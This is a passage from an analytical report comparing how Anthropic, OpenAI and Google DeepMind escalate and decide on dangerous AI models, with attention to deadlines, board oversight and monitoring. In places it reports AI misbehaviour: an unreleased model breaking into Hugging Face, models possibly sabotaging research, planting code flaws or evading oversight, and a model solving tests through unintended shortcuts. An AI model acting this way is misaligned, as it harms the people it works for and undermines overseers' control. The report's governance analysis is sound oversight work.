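Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the LTBT did not use its new power to request a review of the August report, and he thought it should do so next time. METR did publish a fairly light review of one section 67 days after the report came out, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic made no redactions, but a reviewer under the full rules would not have needed its permission to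 publish.

### Every time limit in the policy

The numbers in version 3.4 all concern publication, reporting or review.

| Limit | What starts the clock | What must happen |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 months | The previous Risk Report | Anthropic publishes the next one |
| At most 30 days | The coverage date, up to which a Risk Report must be complete | Anthropic publishes that report |
| 30 days | A determination that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than models already analysed in public | Anthropic publishes an analysis of the model |
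| 1 week | The board and the LTBT receive a Risk Report that is to have external review | External reviewers receive it too |
| 30 days | The reviewers receive the report | Anthropic asks them to have commented publicly |
| Every quarter | The calendar | The board receives an update on reports of noncompliance |
| About every year | The calendar | Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance with procedure |

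None of these restricts how long the chief executive and the RSO may take to decide what to do about a model. The limits on Risk Reports put some indirect pressure on them, because Anthropic cannot publish a report until they have approved it. They must approve one at least every six months, based on fairly recent information. Anthropic used the whole 30-day allowance for the report it published on 14 August, which had a coverage date of 15 July. But the two officers could approve a report on time and still postpone a decision about one of the models it covers.

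Anthropic's 30-day rule for internal models covers only misalignment and automated research. If Larkfield had Anthropic's policy and kept its model inside the company, discovering that the model could help with dangerous viruses would not require a separate analysis within 30 days. One reason for this limit is that the people most likely to misuse such a model are outside the company and do not yet have access to it. But they could steal it, and until the next Risk Report the public might not know that such a model existed.

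The 30-day rule has already led to a dispute. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. The essay *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* argues that version 3.0, then in force, required the company to publish an analysis within 30 days. It also argues that the analysis was due immediately if the early access Anthropic had given a small set of outside customers counted as a public deployment.

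Six weeks is longer than 30 days, so the complaint is plausible. Anthropic changed its approach to these analyses in version 3.3 (May 2026). Under the current wording, the length of internal use would not be enough to decide such a complaint, because the period starts only when the company makes its determination, and outsiders do not normally know when that happens.

### The review before internal deployment

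A model can cause harm inside the company before any Risk Report covers it. Anthropic considers, among other dangers, that a model might undermine safety research, plant hidden flaws in code or tamper with the data used to train its successors. Any of these could begin on the first day of internal use.

Anthropic therefore reviews a model before deploying it internally, and describes the process in about a page of the August Risk Report. The main example is Model 2, which the company uses heavily and, as Axios reported, does not plan to release. Anthropic considers it somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Mowshowitz says the review consists mostly of discussions among the key people involved and has a "much shorter duration" out of practical necessity, presumably compared with the review before a public release. He does not say how many days either review takes.

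The reviewers also rely mostly or entirely on evidence from earlier checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. A model may gain abilities between the last checkpoint staff tested and the version employees start to use. For Model 2, Anthropic dealt with this risk partly by starting with a limited deployment in places where it had better controls.

Mowshowitz welcomes the review but suggests that, if internal use poses the greatest danger, the main review should arguably come before widespread internal use. However, waiting for tests of the finished model would be expensive, and some of the best evidence about how a model behaves comes from watching people use it. A limited first deployment is a sensible compromise because it produces some of that evidence while fewer things can go wrong. Its protection depends on how long the limited stage lasts and what the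 company has to see before moving on. Version 3.4 sets no minimum waiting period for this stage.

Version 3.4 does not require a review before internal deployment. It does commit Anthropic to either keep to the safeguards it describes in a Risk Report or track and report noteworthy changes to them, generally in a later Risk Report. If the review counts as such a safeguard, Anthropic could shorten it further, or skip it for a particular model, and might not have to disclose this for up to six months.

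## OpenAI: advice from the Safety Advisory Group and a decision by company leadership

Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of leaders from across the company, reviews the evidence on a model's risks and recommends what to do about them. The chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, approves or rejects the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees these decisions.

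### Two reports and a recommendation

The SAG first uses the Capabilities Report to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, in which staff list the ways the model could cause severe harm in the planned deployment, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the risk that remains. Staff must also note any important limits of the evidence.

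For each safeguard, staff choose a measure of how well it works and a level it has to reach. If a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon, OpenAI might argue that the model refuses dangerous requests, that monitors would catch abusive users before they made much progress, or that only trusted customers have access. To test the refusals, it could hire experts to try to get around them and record how often they succeed for a given amount of effort. OpenAI gives such tests as examples and does not commit to any of them.

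The SAG considers this report together with the model's abilities, the threat, and the risk that other companies' models already pose. It can recommend deployment or ask for more evaluation of the safeguards. If it finds the safeguards insufficient, it can propose better ones or a different kind of release. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk of severe harm.

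This stage may be short for most models, because OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards from earlier releases. It will probably take longest when a model has a new dangerous ability and the company has to build and test new safeguards. The SAG can then ask for further evaluation any number of times.

OpenAI also allows itself to change the required safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. It must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve a Risk Report if a similar argument plays a major role in it. OpenAI has no such requirement, so its chief executive could approve the change without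 waiting for the board.

### Who can overrule whom

OpenAI's leadership appoints the SAG's members and chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership may reappoint them, so the chief executive chooses the advisers and can decline to renew them. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, which prevents deadlock but also means that a recommendation may not reflect the majority's view.

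Leadership makes "all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks", and can do so without the SAG's participation. OpenAI explains that the group cannot "filibuster", a US Senate term for blocking a vote by prolonging debate.

This clause limits how long the SAG can delay a decision, which makes sense when a model in use turns out to be dangerous and leadership needs to act quickly. But OpenAI did not confine the clause to emergencies or to decisions that add protection, so leadership could also use it to release a model while the SAG was still waiting for a laboratory study. A narrower clause could have let the chief executive restrict a model without the SAG's advice but required that advice before a release.

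The board can reverse a decision or order a different course of action "where necessary". Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports from leadership. However, the company does not have to wait for either to approve a decision before it takes effect. The board could presumably order a pause, but it would first need to know about the decision.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company from earlier, followed OpenAI's rules and released its model on 3 April, the day the chief executive decided. Its board committee would consider the decision on 14 May, when customers had been using the model for 41 days. The board could still withdraw the model if it ran on Larkfield's own computers, but if Larkfield had published the weights, the board could not recover the copies others had downloaded.

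### What changed after the first version

The first version of the framework (OpenAI, 2023) already gave leadership the final decision, prevented the SAG from blocking decisions by delaying them, and allowed the board to reverse decisions. Since then, OpenAI has mainly changed what the board is told and how the company prepares for urgent cases.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | Chief executive or a designated person | The same |
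| Appointment of the SAG | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership |
| Regular reports | Monthly, to the SAG, leadership and the board | None specified |
| Information for the board | Documentation it receives without asking | "Visibility into processes", and more on request |
| Board's power to reverse a decision | Yes | Yes |
| Fast track for urgent risks | At the request of the Preparedness team | At the request of an unspecified "we" |
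| Safety drills | Recommended at least yearly | Lower priority |
| Testing trigger during development | More than a twofold increase in effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | Forecasts that the model may pose a severe risk |
| Condition for release | Risk of "medium" or below after safeguards | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |

The 2023 version gave the board much earlier warning. When the SAG chair forwarded a case to leadership, the board received it too, along with a draft of possible next steps. The Preparedness team, which ran the tests and forecasts, also sent the board a report every month unless the SAG chair, leadership or the board changed the schedule. OpenAI may still do some of this, but version 2 no longer requires it. The board can still reverse decisions, but it may now hear about them too late for a reversal to help much.

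The wording of the fast track is almost the same in the 2023 version and version 2. Under both, the SAG chair is to coordinate with leadership for an "immediate reaction", but neither gives a number of hours or days. The Preparedness team had the right to ask for the fast track in 2023, but version 2 does not name anyone who can insist on it.

OpenAI gave up more of its preparation for using the fast track. The 2023 version called for drills to practise responding to a fast-moving emergency, including under pressure from the company's own business and culture. In version 2, OpenAI gave drills a lower priority and turned to continuous red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. Red-teaming can test whether a filter works, but not whether the SAG chair can reach the chief executive at a weekend and get a decision. Drills could also have given OpenAI a realistic idea of how long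 its process takes.

The new condition for release has a better justification. OpenAI had planned to repeat its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place and see whether the risk score fell, but it now calls that approach flawed. A model might refuse every question on a test and still answer the same questions when a skilled attacker disguises them, so examining each safeguard separately should reveal more. However, the word "sufficiently" leaves more to the judgement of the SAG and the chief executive than a fixed risk level did.

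### What the Frontier Governance Framework adds

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for the Californian and European rules, covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It applies to released models and, in some cases, to internal models that might evade oversight.

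The document's main addition is a process for handling incidents, which can reveal dangers that tests missed. OpenAI may learn of possible incidents through automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Under a separate AI Safety Incident Response Plan, staff assess whether the event qualifies as an incident, how severe it is and which teams need to know. Response teams then contain the harm if necessary and look for the root cause. Longer-term fixes follow after the investigation. OpenAI also checks whether it must report the incident to the authorities and promises to meet their deadlines, but it gives no time limits for its own triage or investigation.

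OpenAI also says which of its companies is responsible under each law. OpenAI OpCo LLC handles compliance in California, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is the official provider of its most powerful models in the European Union. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. This adds a second board to the chain, but OpenAI does not say whether that board could stop a release. For details of deployment decisions, it refers readers to the page in the Preparedness Framework that gives the chief executive the final say.

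The two frameworks also differ in how they are changed. The SAG reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides. For the Frontier Governance Framework, the SAG and several senior officers, including the head of preparedness and the general counsel, may propose changes, and the legal department oversees the process. OpenAI presents material changes to the SSC and the Irish board "for oversight" and publishes them, with reasons, within 30 days of the update. The heading of this passage refers to an "approval process", but the passage does not identify who approves a change.

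When OpenAI accepts the risks of a model, it must record its justification and the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. This record could help staff reopen the decision if one of those conditions comes true, because they would not first have to argue about whether to review it. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI must also update its published Model Report if it has reason to believe that the basis for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. It must first complete a new risk assessment, which has no deadline.

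### Where the time limits are

Neither framework sets a time limit for any step between a finding and a decision. There is no deadline for staff to submit a Capabilities Report, for the SAG to review it, for leadership to respond to the SAG's recommendation, or for the SSC to review that response.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) set much tighter limits for some other work. It describes new monitoring of models during training and testing, after an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

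| Where OpenAI states it | Limit | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework | At least once a year | OpenAI reviews the framework |
| Frontier Governance Framework | Every six months | OpenAI decides whether to update the Model Reports for its most capable models |
| Frontier Governance Framework | Within 30 days of a material update | OpenAI publishes the changes and its reasons |
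| Frontier Governance Framework | At least every 12 months | OpenAI assesses whether the framework is adequate |
| August 2026 post | Within 30 minutes after the monitoring system surfaces concerning activity | The system issues an alert, as a target |
| August 2026 post | 30 minutes, apparently from a highest-priority alert | Staff pause the activity unless they have established that the alert was false |

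Under the rule about pausing, the monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams if it detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. They can let the activity continue only if they conclusively determine within half an hour that the alert was a false positive, so a delay leads to a pause. Under the Preparedness Framework, by contrast, a delay by the SAG or leadership has no automatic consequence.

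A security alert is simpler than a capability threshold, so the SAG would need more than 30 minutes to settle a hard case. But OpenAI has shown that it is willing to set a deadline and decide in advance what happens if staff miss it. OpenAI described this as part of its "current implementation" and has not put it in either framework, which makes the rule easier to change.

OpenAI counts the 30 minutes for an alert from the moment its monitoring system surfaces the concerning activity. If the system took two hours to detect something, OpenAI could meet its target two and a half hours after the model acted. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) instead describes a target of 30 minutes from the activity itself.

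The Preparedness Framework suggests evaluating safeguards partly by measuring how quickly OpenAI's monitoring teams detect and stop abuse, and how long it takes to fix a newly discovered jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's refusals. OpenAI could also measure how quickly the SAG and the chief executive respond, but version 2 does not propose this.

### Whether the text guarantees any safeguard

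Because leadership makes the final decision, critics doubt that the framework guarantees much. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) analyses version 2 using affordance theory, which concerns how a thing's features shape what people can do with it. A speed bump, for example, discourages fast driving without preventing it. The paper examines which actions the framework requests, encourages or merely allows, and compares the framework's coverage with a large catalogue of AI risks.

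One analysis of OpenAI's framework found that it requests evaluation of only a small minority of AI risks. The analysis also found that the framework encourages OpenAI to deploy systems with "Medium" capabilities for unintentionally enabling severe harm, and allows the chief executive to deploy systems with even more dangerous capabilities.

The narrow coverage is largely deliberate, since OpenAI limits the framework to severe harms and handles other risks elsewhere. OpenAI removed the "Medium" level in version 2, so the finding about "Medium" systems presumably refers to models below the High threshold, for which the framework requires no special safeguards. Whether that is reckless depends on where OpenAI sets the threshold.

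The most serious finding is about the chief executive, and the text supports it. OpenAI does require a model at the High level to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before deployment, so a chief executive who released such a model with no safeguards would plainly break that rule. But if the SAG called the safeguards insufficient and the chief executive disagreed, the chief executive's view would prevail, because leadership also decides which remaining risks to accept.

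AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also criticizes the sections on safeguards for generally not saying how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". For example, "sufficiently minimize" could mean that 90% of attacks would fail or that 99.9% would. AI Lab Watch still considered version 2 clearly better than the first, partly because it emphasized the risk that a misaligned model might cause harm inside the company.

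OpenAI's framework holds leadership accountable for its decisions in several ways. The board can reverse a bad decision. For major deployments, the company publishes its test results and its reasons for going ahead, and it describes the safeguards on models beyond the High threshold. The SAG's decisions and reasoning are recorded, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. A chief executive who overruled the SAG would have to expect questions from the board and from many well-informed colleagues.

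These checks discourage leadership from ignoring the SAG, but they have gaps. OpenAI does not expressly promise to publish the group's recommendation, so the public might never learn that leadership had rejected it. The disclosures also concern major deployments, and a decision to keep using a risky model inside the company might not count as one. Coggins and colleagues are right that the text leaves the choice to the chief executive, but the accountability provisions give that person reasons to choose well. This offers some protection, though less than a rule would.

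Outside scrutiny has grown since the analysis appeared. In November 2026, OpenAI began letting METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The arrangement includes protocols for resolving disputes, talking to employees and publishing results. The assessors may notice problems that a published summary would leave out, but they have no role in the framework's decision process.

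### A dispute about the Preparedness team

The process also depends on the people who prepare the evidence. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report, which OpenAI has disputed, that the company disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face incident. Responsibility reportedly moved to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people in charge of biological and cyber risks. OpenAI reportedly described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

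OpenAI denied this. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report. The Next Web added OpenAI's response to its article and acknowledged that it should have asked for comment before publishing.

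The two sides seem to agree that separate leaders handle the separate risks, but disagree about whether this still counts as a team. Constantin was concerned that no single team now has an overview of all the risks. A common head of safety could have one, if given enough time and staff to compare evidence across subjects. Specialists inside research teams may also see worrying results sooner, but they work more closely with colleagues who want to finish the model.

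Under the 2023 framework, breaking up the team would have left nobody to write the monthly reports or request the fast track. Version 2 does not assign any duties to the team by name, so OpenAI could reorganise it without violating the current framework. If worrying findings then took longer to reach the SAG, no deadline in the framework would reveal the delay.

### The promised new version

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment, but gave no date for the change. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. It also argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which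 a model learns from rewards for its actions. This would add a check during training, well before the release decisions that make up most of the SAG's work under version 2.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, explains the company's approach to safeguards from research through to release, but does not replace the framework. OpenAI had apparently not published the new version of the framework by early December.

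In version 2, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It had not done so by 1 September, when *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first Critical model.

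## Google DeepMind: a response plan reviewed by corporate governance bodies

Anthropic and OpenAI both identify who makes the final decision about a dangerous model. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) gives that role to "the appropriate governance function", without naming a person or committee. Version 3.1 was still the newest edition in late September, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026).

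### From an alert to an approval

Escalation starts when a model reaches an alert threshold, which Google sets slightly below a Critical Capability Level (CCL). Staff assess how close the model is to the CCL, analyse the risk and draw up a response plan, which usually consists mainly of safeguards. The framework's glossary describes these plans as preparation "for future models reaching a CCL". If the alert comes early enough, Google can build the safeguards before it has a model that needs them.

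Staff then develop and test the safeguards, repeating both steps as necessary. They might give the model more safety training, monitor its use, verify users' identities or pay outsiders to report flaws, all to protect against misuse. They describe the remaining danger in a *residual risk assessment*, which can take into account how well the safeguards work, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, how widely Google plans to release the model, and what other companies' models can already do.

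The comparison with other companies' models is the marginal-risk argument. Anthropic and OpenAI attach extra conditions to it, while Google lists it among the ordinary considerations for misuse and requires no extra approval or announcement. This makes the process quicker but also makes the argument easier to rely on.

If the model has reached a CCL, staff must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the company has reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. For a model that could help with cyberattacks, they might combine evidence that it refuses dangerous requests, that attackers struggle to get around the refusals, and that only a small group will have access. The first version of the framework called for a safety case only at one of its higher levels of protection. Google DeepMind (2025) extended the requirement to all critical capabilities in version 2.0 because it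 believed they warranted this thorough a process.

The last step before release is approval. Google may release a model that has reached a threshold "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable". The governance function must also consider the safety case, if there is one. If the threshold concerns AI research or loss of human control, Google also needs this approval for high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research. After deployment, staff must submit any material update to a safety case to the governance function for review.

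### The bodies that disappeared from the text

Section 4 of version 3.1, on governance, is three sentences long. Google says it has a "well-established and comprehensive internal governance structure", with responsibilities allocated "across all levels of the organization". The section also mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews, and "escalation procedures to ensure appropriate oversight". It does not name any council or officer, describe anyone's powers or specify who makes the final decision.

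Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) was more specific. It required "appropriate corporate governance bodies" to review and approve the response plan, and named three such bodies as examples.

| Version | Bodies named | What needs their approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | None | No approval by a governance body specified |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, Google Trust & Compliance Council | The response plan after an alert; the safety case before general release |
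| 3.0 (September 2025) | None | The safety case before any external deployment, and before large-scale internal deployment for AI research thresholds |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | None | The residual risk, with a safety case at a CCL, before external deployment and some high-risk internal deployment |

Even version 2.0 did not assign each council a separate role in approving plans, since it joined the three names with "and/or". The only council with a duty of its own was the AGI Safety Council, which had to review periodically how the company was carrying out the framework. A post by Google DeepMind (2025) identifies its leader as Shane Legg, the company's co-founder and chief AGI scientist. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks.)

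Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) dropped both the requirement that governance bodies approve response plans and the names of those bodies, and version 3.1 did not restore either. This can delay review. Suppose a company followed version 3.1, and its model reached an alert threshold on 2 March. Staff could spend until the summer writing a response plan, and no governance body would have to see it until the company wanted to deploy a model that had reached a threshold. Under version 2.0, a council would have had to approve the plan first, and could have asked for better safeguards while there was still time to build them.

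The later versions are stricter about deployment. Version 2.0 required approval only for "general availability", so Google could have given a dangerous model to selected customers without approval. Version 3.0 extended the requirement to all external deployments. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that large internal deployments can also pose a risk when a model is capable of advanced AI research, so the company began reviewing safety cases for those as well.

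### Words used instead of time limits

Version 3.1 does not specify a number of days, weeks or months for any step. The only interval it gives is for the framework itself, which Google promises to review at least once a year. This wording is slightly weaker than in version 3.0, where Google promised to update the framework that often.

| Wording in version 3.1 | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| "periodically"; "at least once a year" | Review of the framework |
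| "periodic" | Risk assessments of models that might evade human oversight |
| "as appropriate" | Risk management during development and after deployment |
| "prior to the first external deployment" | Full assessment of a new frontier model |
| "upon the completion of a post-training run" | The shorter check on later versions of a model |
| "where appropriate" | Applying safeguards before a model reaches a threshold |
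| "only after" | Deployment, which must follow approval |
| No expression of time | Writing the response plan, completing the safety case, and the governance function's review |

Two of these phrases, "prior to" and "only after", constrain the company by fixing the order of the steps. An outsider who learned that Google had released a model before the approval would know that it had broken the rule. But the phrases don't limit how long any step takes.

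Google also "aims" to share information with government authorities if a model reaches a CCL and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but it doesn't say how soon it would do so.

In its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. These intervals gave outsiders something to check, though they did not limit the time for a decision. Version 2.0 replaced the intervals with the word "regularly".

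### The alerts for Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessors

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how the company handled an alert. Google measured the model's ability to help with cyberattacks using twelve hard challenges, each built around a single task, such as writing an attack on a known software flaw. The model had between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, and Google counted a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeded.

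Gemini 3 Pro solved eleven of the twelve, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models. It solved two of the eleven through shortcuts the testers had not intended. Google's experts read the transcripts, concluded that the model could probably have solved both properly, and counted them. The result put Gemini 3 Pro above the alert threshold.

Google had expected these challenges to become too easy and had worked with an outside company on a harder set of 13, which simulate whole attacks with several stages. In preliminary results, Gemini 3 Pro could not complete any of them from start to finish. Google concluded that the model had not reached the CCL, judged it acceptable to deploy and kept using its existing kinds of safeguards against cyber misuse.

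That conclusion ended the formal escalation process. Under version 3.0, a model below every CCL could be released without a safety case, so the framework did not require the governance function to approve Gemini 3 Pro. The deciding judgement therefore came from the cybersecurity experts who reviewed the results. The report identifies them as the people who make this judgement, which the framework does not. A similar cyber finding under version 3.1 could also stop with the experts, because none of the lower, tracked levels that Google added in April covers cybersecurity.

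Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had already reached the same cyber alert threshold, presumably while version 2.0 was in force. If so, a governance body should have approved a response plan. The Gemini 3 Pro report mentions the earlier alerts but not a plan or an approval. Its account of the alerts also gives no dates for the tests, the experts' conclusions or the decision to deploy, so readers cannot tell how long each step took.

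Google at first could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the biological and chemical CCL. In such cases, it labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies safeguards accordingly, much as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. Further analysis convinced Google that Deep Think was below the CCL, but the report does not give how long this analysis took either.

The later Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold for biological and chemical risks, although it outperformed Deep Think on some biology tests. Between the two evaluations, Google had changed its method to focus more directly on the extra harm a model might cause in the real world. But its own experts and outside testers also found that the model saved time but generally gave too little new or detailed information to help people with limited resources carry out an attack.

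Still, the alert disappeared while some test scores were rising, and Google did not publish a score under the old method to show how much of the change came from the new method. Google kept the safeguards in place as a precaution, so the reclassification probably made little practical difference this time.

### The staged release of Gemini 4 Argon

Google released its next major model, Gemini 4 Argon, in two stages. On 30 September 2026 it gave access only to selected users, as Digital Journal reported in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, Kovacs (2026) identified these users as trusted cyber defenders in Google's Fairwind Program. Google opened the model to everyone on 13 October, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

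The chain in version 3.1 suits this approach. Google may consider the size of a release when it assesses the remaining risk, so the governance function could accept a small private release while staff were still strengthening the safeguards for a public one. The two releases were 13 days apart, but the review may have begun well before 30 September, so we can't tell from that interval how long the governance function deliberated.

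Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is far longer than the report on Gemini 3 Pro and includes assessments against the new tracked levels. Google found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, though it found some components becoming automated, with humans still involved. Partial automation alone would not meet Google's backward-looking acceleration threshold.

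### Is the governance section too thin?

A review in the newsletter Frontier Risk, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the new version a meaningful improvement but calls its governance section "thin". The reviewer, who was not speaking for GovAI as an organisation, objects that Google does not say who makes each decision, how concerns move up the company, whether anyone can stop a deployment, or how the company settles disagreements between teams. The review also criticises the lack of detail about when outside experts take part and what information they receive.

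The text mostly supports this. Google mentions escalation procedures but doesn't describe any, and it has no rule for resolving disagreements, whereas OpenAI gives its leadership the final decision. The criticism about blocking a deployment needs a small qualification, because Google may not externally deploy a model that has reached a threshold without its governance function's approval. But the text doesn't identify who can refuse approval, or whether a more senior executive could overrule a refusal.

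Google has reasonable grounds for not fixing a single review route. It is a very large company with existing review bodies, and a biological risk may need different reviewers from a risk that a model will sabotage research. A fixed route could force every case to wait for the same committee. Council names and responsibilities also change, and Google may not want to revise its safety framework after every reorganisation. In August, Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* that about 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks would move from Google DeepMind to Google's public policy division, starting in September.

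There is also some evidence that an established body makes these decisions. Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind "which approves model releases". This forum may well be the "appropriate governance function" for most releases, and it may have approved models such as Gemini 3 Pro even when the framework did not require approval. The same report describes an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and board members of its parent company, Alphabet. The council makes recommendations on long-term risks and opportunities, and the report does not mention it voting on individual models.

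The defence is a better argument for flexibility than for leaving out every name. Version 2.0 allowed for different routes by listing its three councils as examples, and Google could do the same with the Launch Review forum. It could also specify who decides if the forum's members disagree. With these changes, Google could still send different cases to different people, and employees with a worrying result would know whose decision they were waiting for.

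## What may continue while a decision is pending

Google's unnamed governance function could spend months reviewing a dangerous model and do little harm, provided nobody used the model in the meantime.

Suppose that each day Larkfield's model is in use without stronger safeguards carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious incident. The total chance is about 0.3 per cent over the 32 days before the chief executive decides, and about 0.7 per cent over the 73 days before the board committee meets. If Larkfield switches the model off on 2 March, it avoids that risk however long the decision takes, but it loses revenue and security teams cannot use the model to find flaws in their own software. The calculation leaves out harm that continues after the model is switched off. For example, if the model has already helped to train its successor, switching it off in May will not undo that.

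Stopping at one stage may not reduce the risks at another. Withholding a model from customers makes misuse by criminals harder, but the model could still tamper with code inside the company. OpenAI had not released the model that broke into Hugging Face. The table therefore lists separate default rules for training, internal deployment and public release once a model has reached a threshold.

| Framework | Training | Internal deployment | Public release |
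|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | High: may continue under security controls. Critical: must halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards | High in cybersecurity: large-scale use must wait for safeguards against the model's own harmful behaviour. Critical: no separate rule, but safeguards must already cover development | Must wait for sufficient safeguards |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | May continue, except in two scenarios that depend on competitors | May continue, with the same exceptions | May go ahead if the Responsible Scaling Officer approves, with the same exceptions |
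| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | May continue | Some high-risk uses must wait for approval if the threshold concerns AI research or loss of human control | Must wait for approval |

Most of these rules apply only after the company determines that the model has reached the threshold. Until then, all three companies may generally keep training the model and using it internally. A delay in making this determination can therefore do more harm than a delay in the decision that follows.

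### OpenAI's instruction to halt

Of the three companies, OpenAI has the strictest default for models at its Critical level. For cybersecurity, it must "halt further development" until it has specified "safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". The wording for biology and self-improvement is almost the same.

On its own, OpenAI's halt clause would let training resume as soon as the company specified the safeguard standards, even if it had not yet built or tested the safeguards. However, OpenAI also requires sufficient safeguards during the development of a Critical model. Together, the two rules probably mean that OpenAI must write the standards and then meet them before it continues training, but OpenAI does not explain how the rules fit together.

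OpenAI's framework also sets no minimum or maximum time for writing the standards, so the halt could be of any length. If OpenAI had the standards ready before any model reached the Critical level, there would be no halt. This was apparently the plan, since the company expected to update its framework before it had such a model. Preparing early is sensible, because the halt is meant to prevent development without protection. But version 2 contains no Critical standard for outsiders to compare with whatever the company writes, and OpenAI's leadership, which bears the commercial cost of a halt, can end it by approving changes to the framework.

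OpenAI's exception for marginal risk, described earlier, covers the Critical level as well as High, so OpenAI could lower its own safeguard requirements in response to a competitor's poorly protected Critical model.

The scope of the halt is uncertain too. "Further development" could mean only more training of the model that crossed the threshold, or also work on any successor with similar abilities. On the narrower reading, OpenAI could stop training one model and use it to help build the next. The rule about safeguards during development would still apply to the first model, but the halt would not slow the research much.

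A suspicion does not halt training either. OpenAI requires extra safeguards once it forecasts that a model will reach the Critical level, but it does not tell staff to stop training while the Safety Advisory Group investigates. OpenAI first had to apply these rules to Astra, which it designated Critical on 1 September 2026. Two weeks earlier, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) had reported a pause in the company's frontier training.

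### The commitment Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic also had a default that covered training. In its notes on the October 2024 revision, Anthropic described it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Under this commitment, Anthropic had to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level even if every competitor carried on without protection.

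In version 3.0, Anthropic replaced this commitment with a list of measures it plans to take regardless of what others do and a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone.

The two lists are similar for some dangers. Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic training make known kinds of biological weapons, and it expects these protections to meet the industry-wide recommendation.

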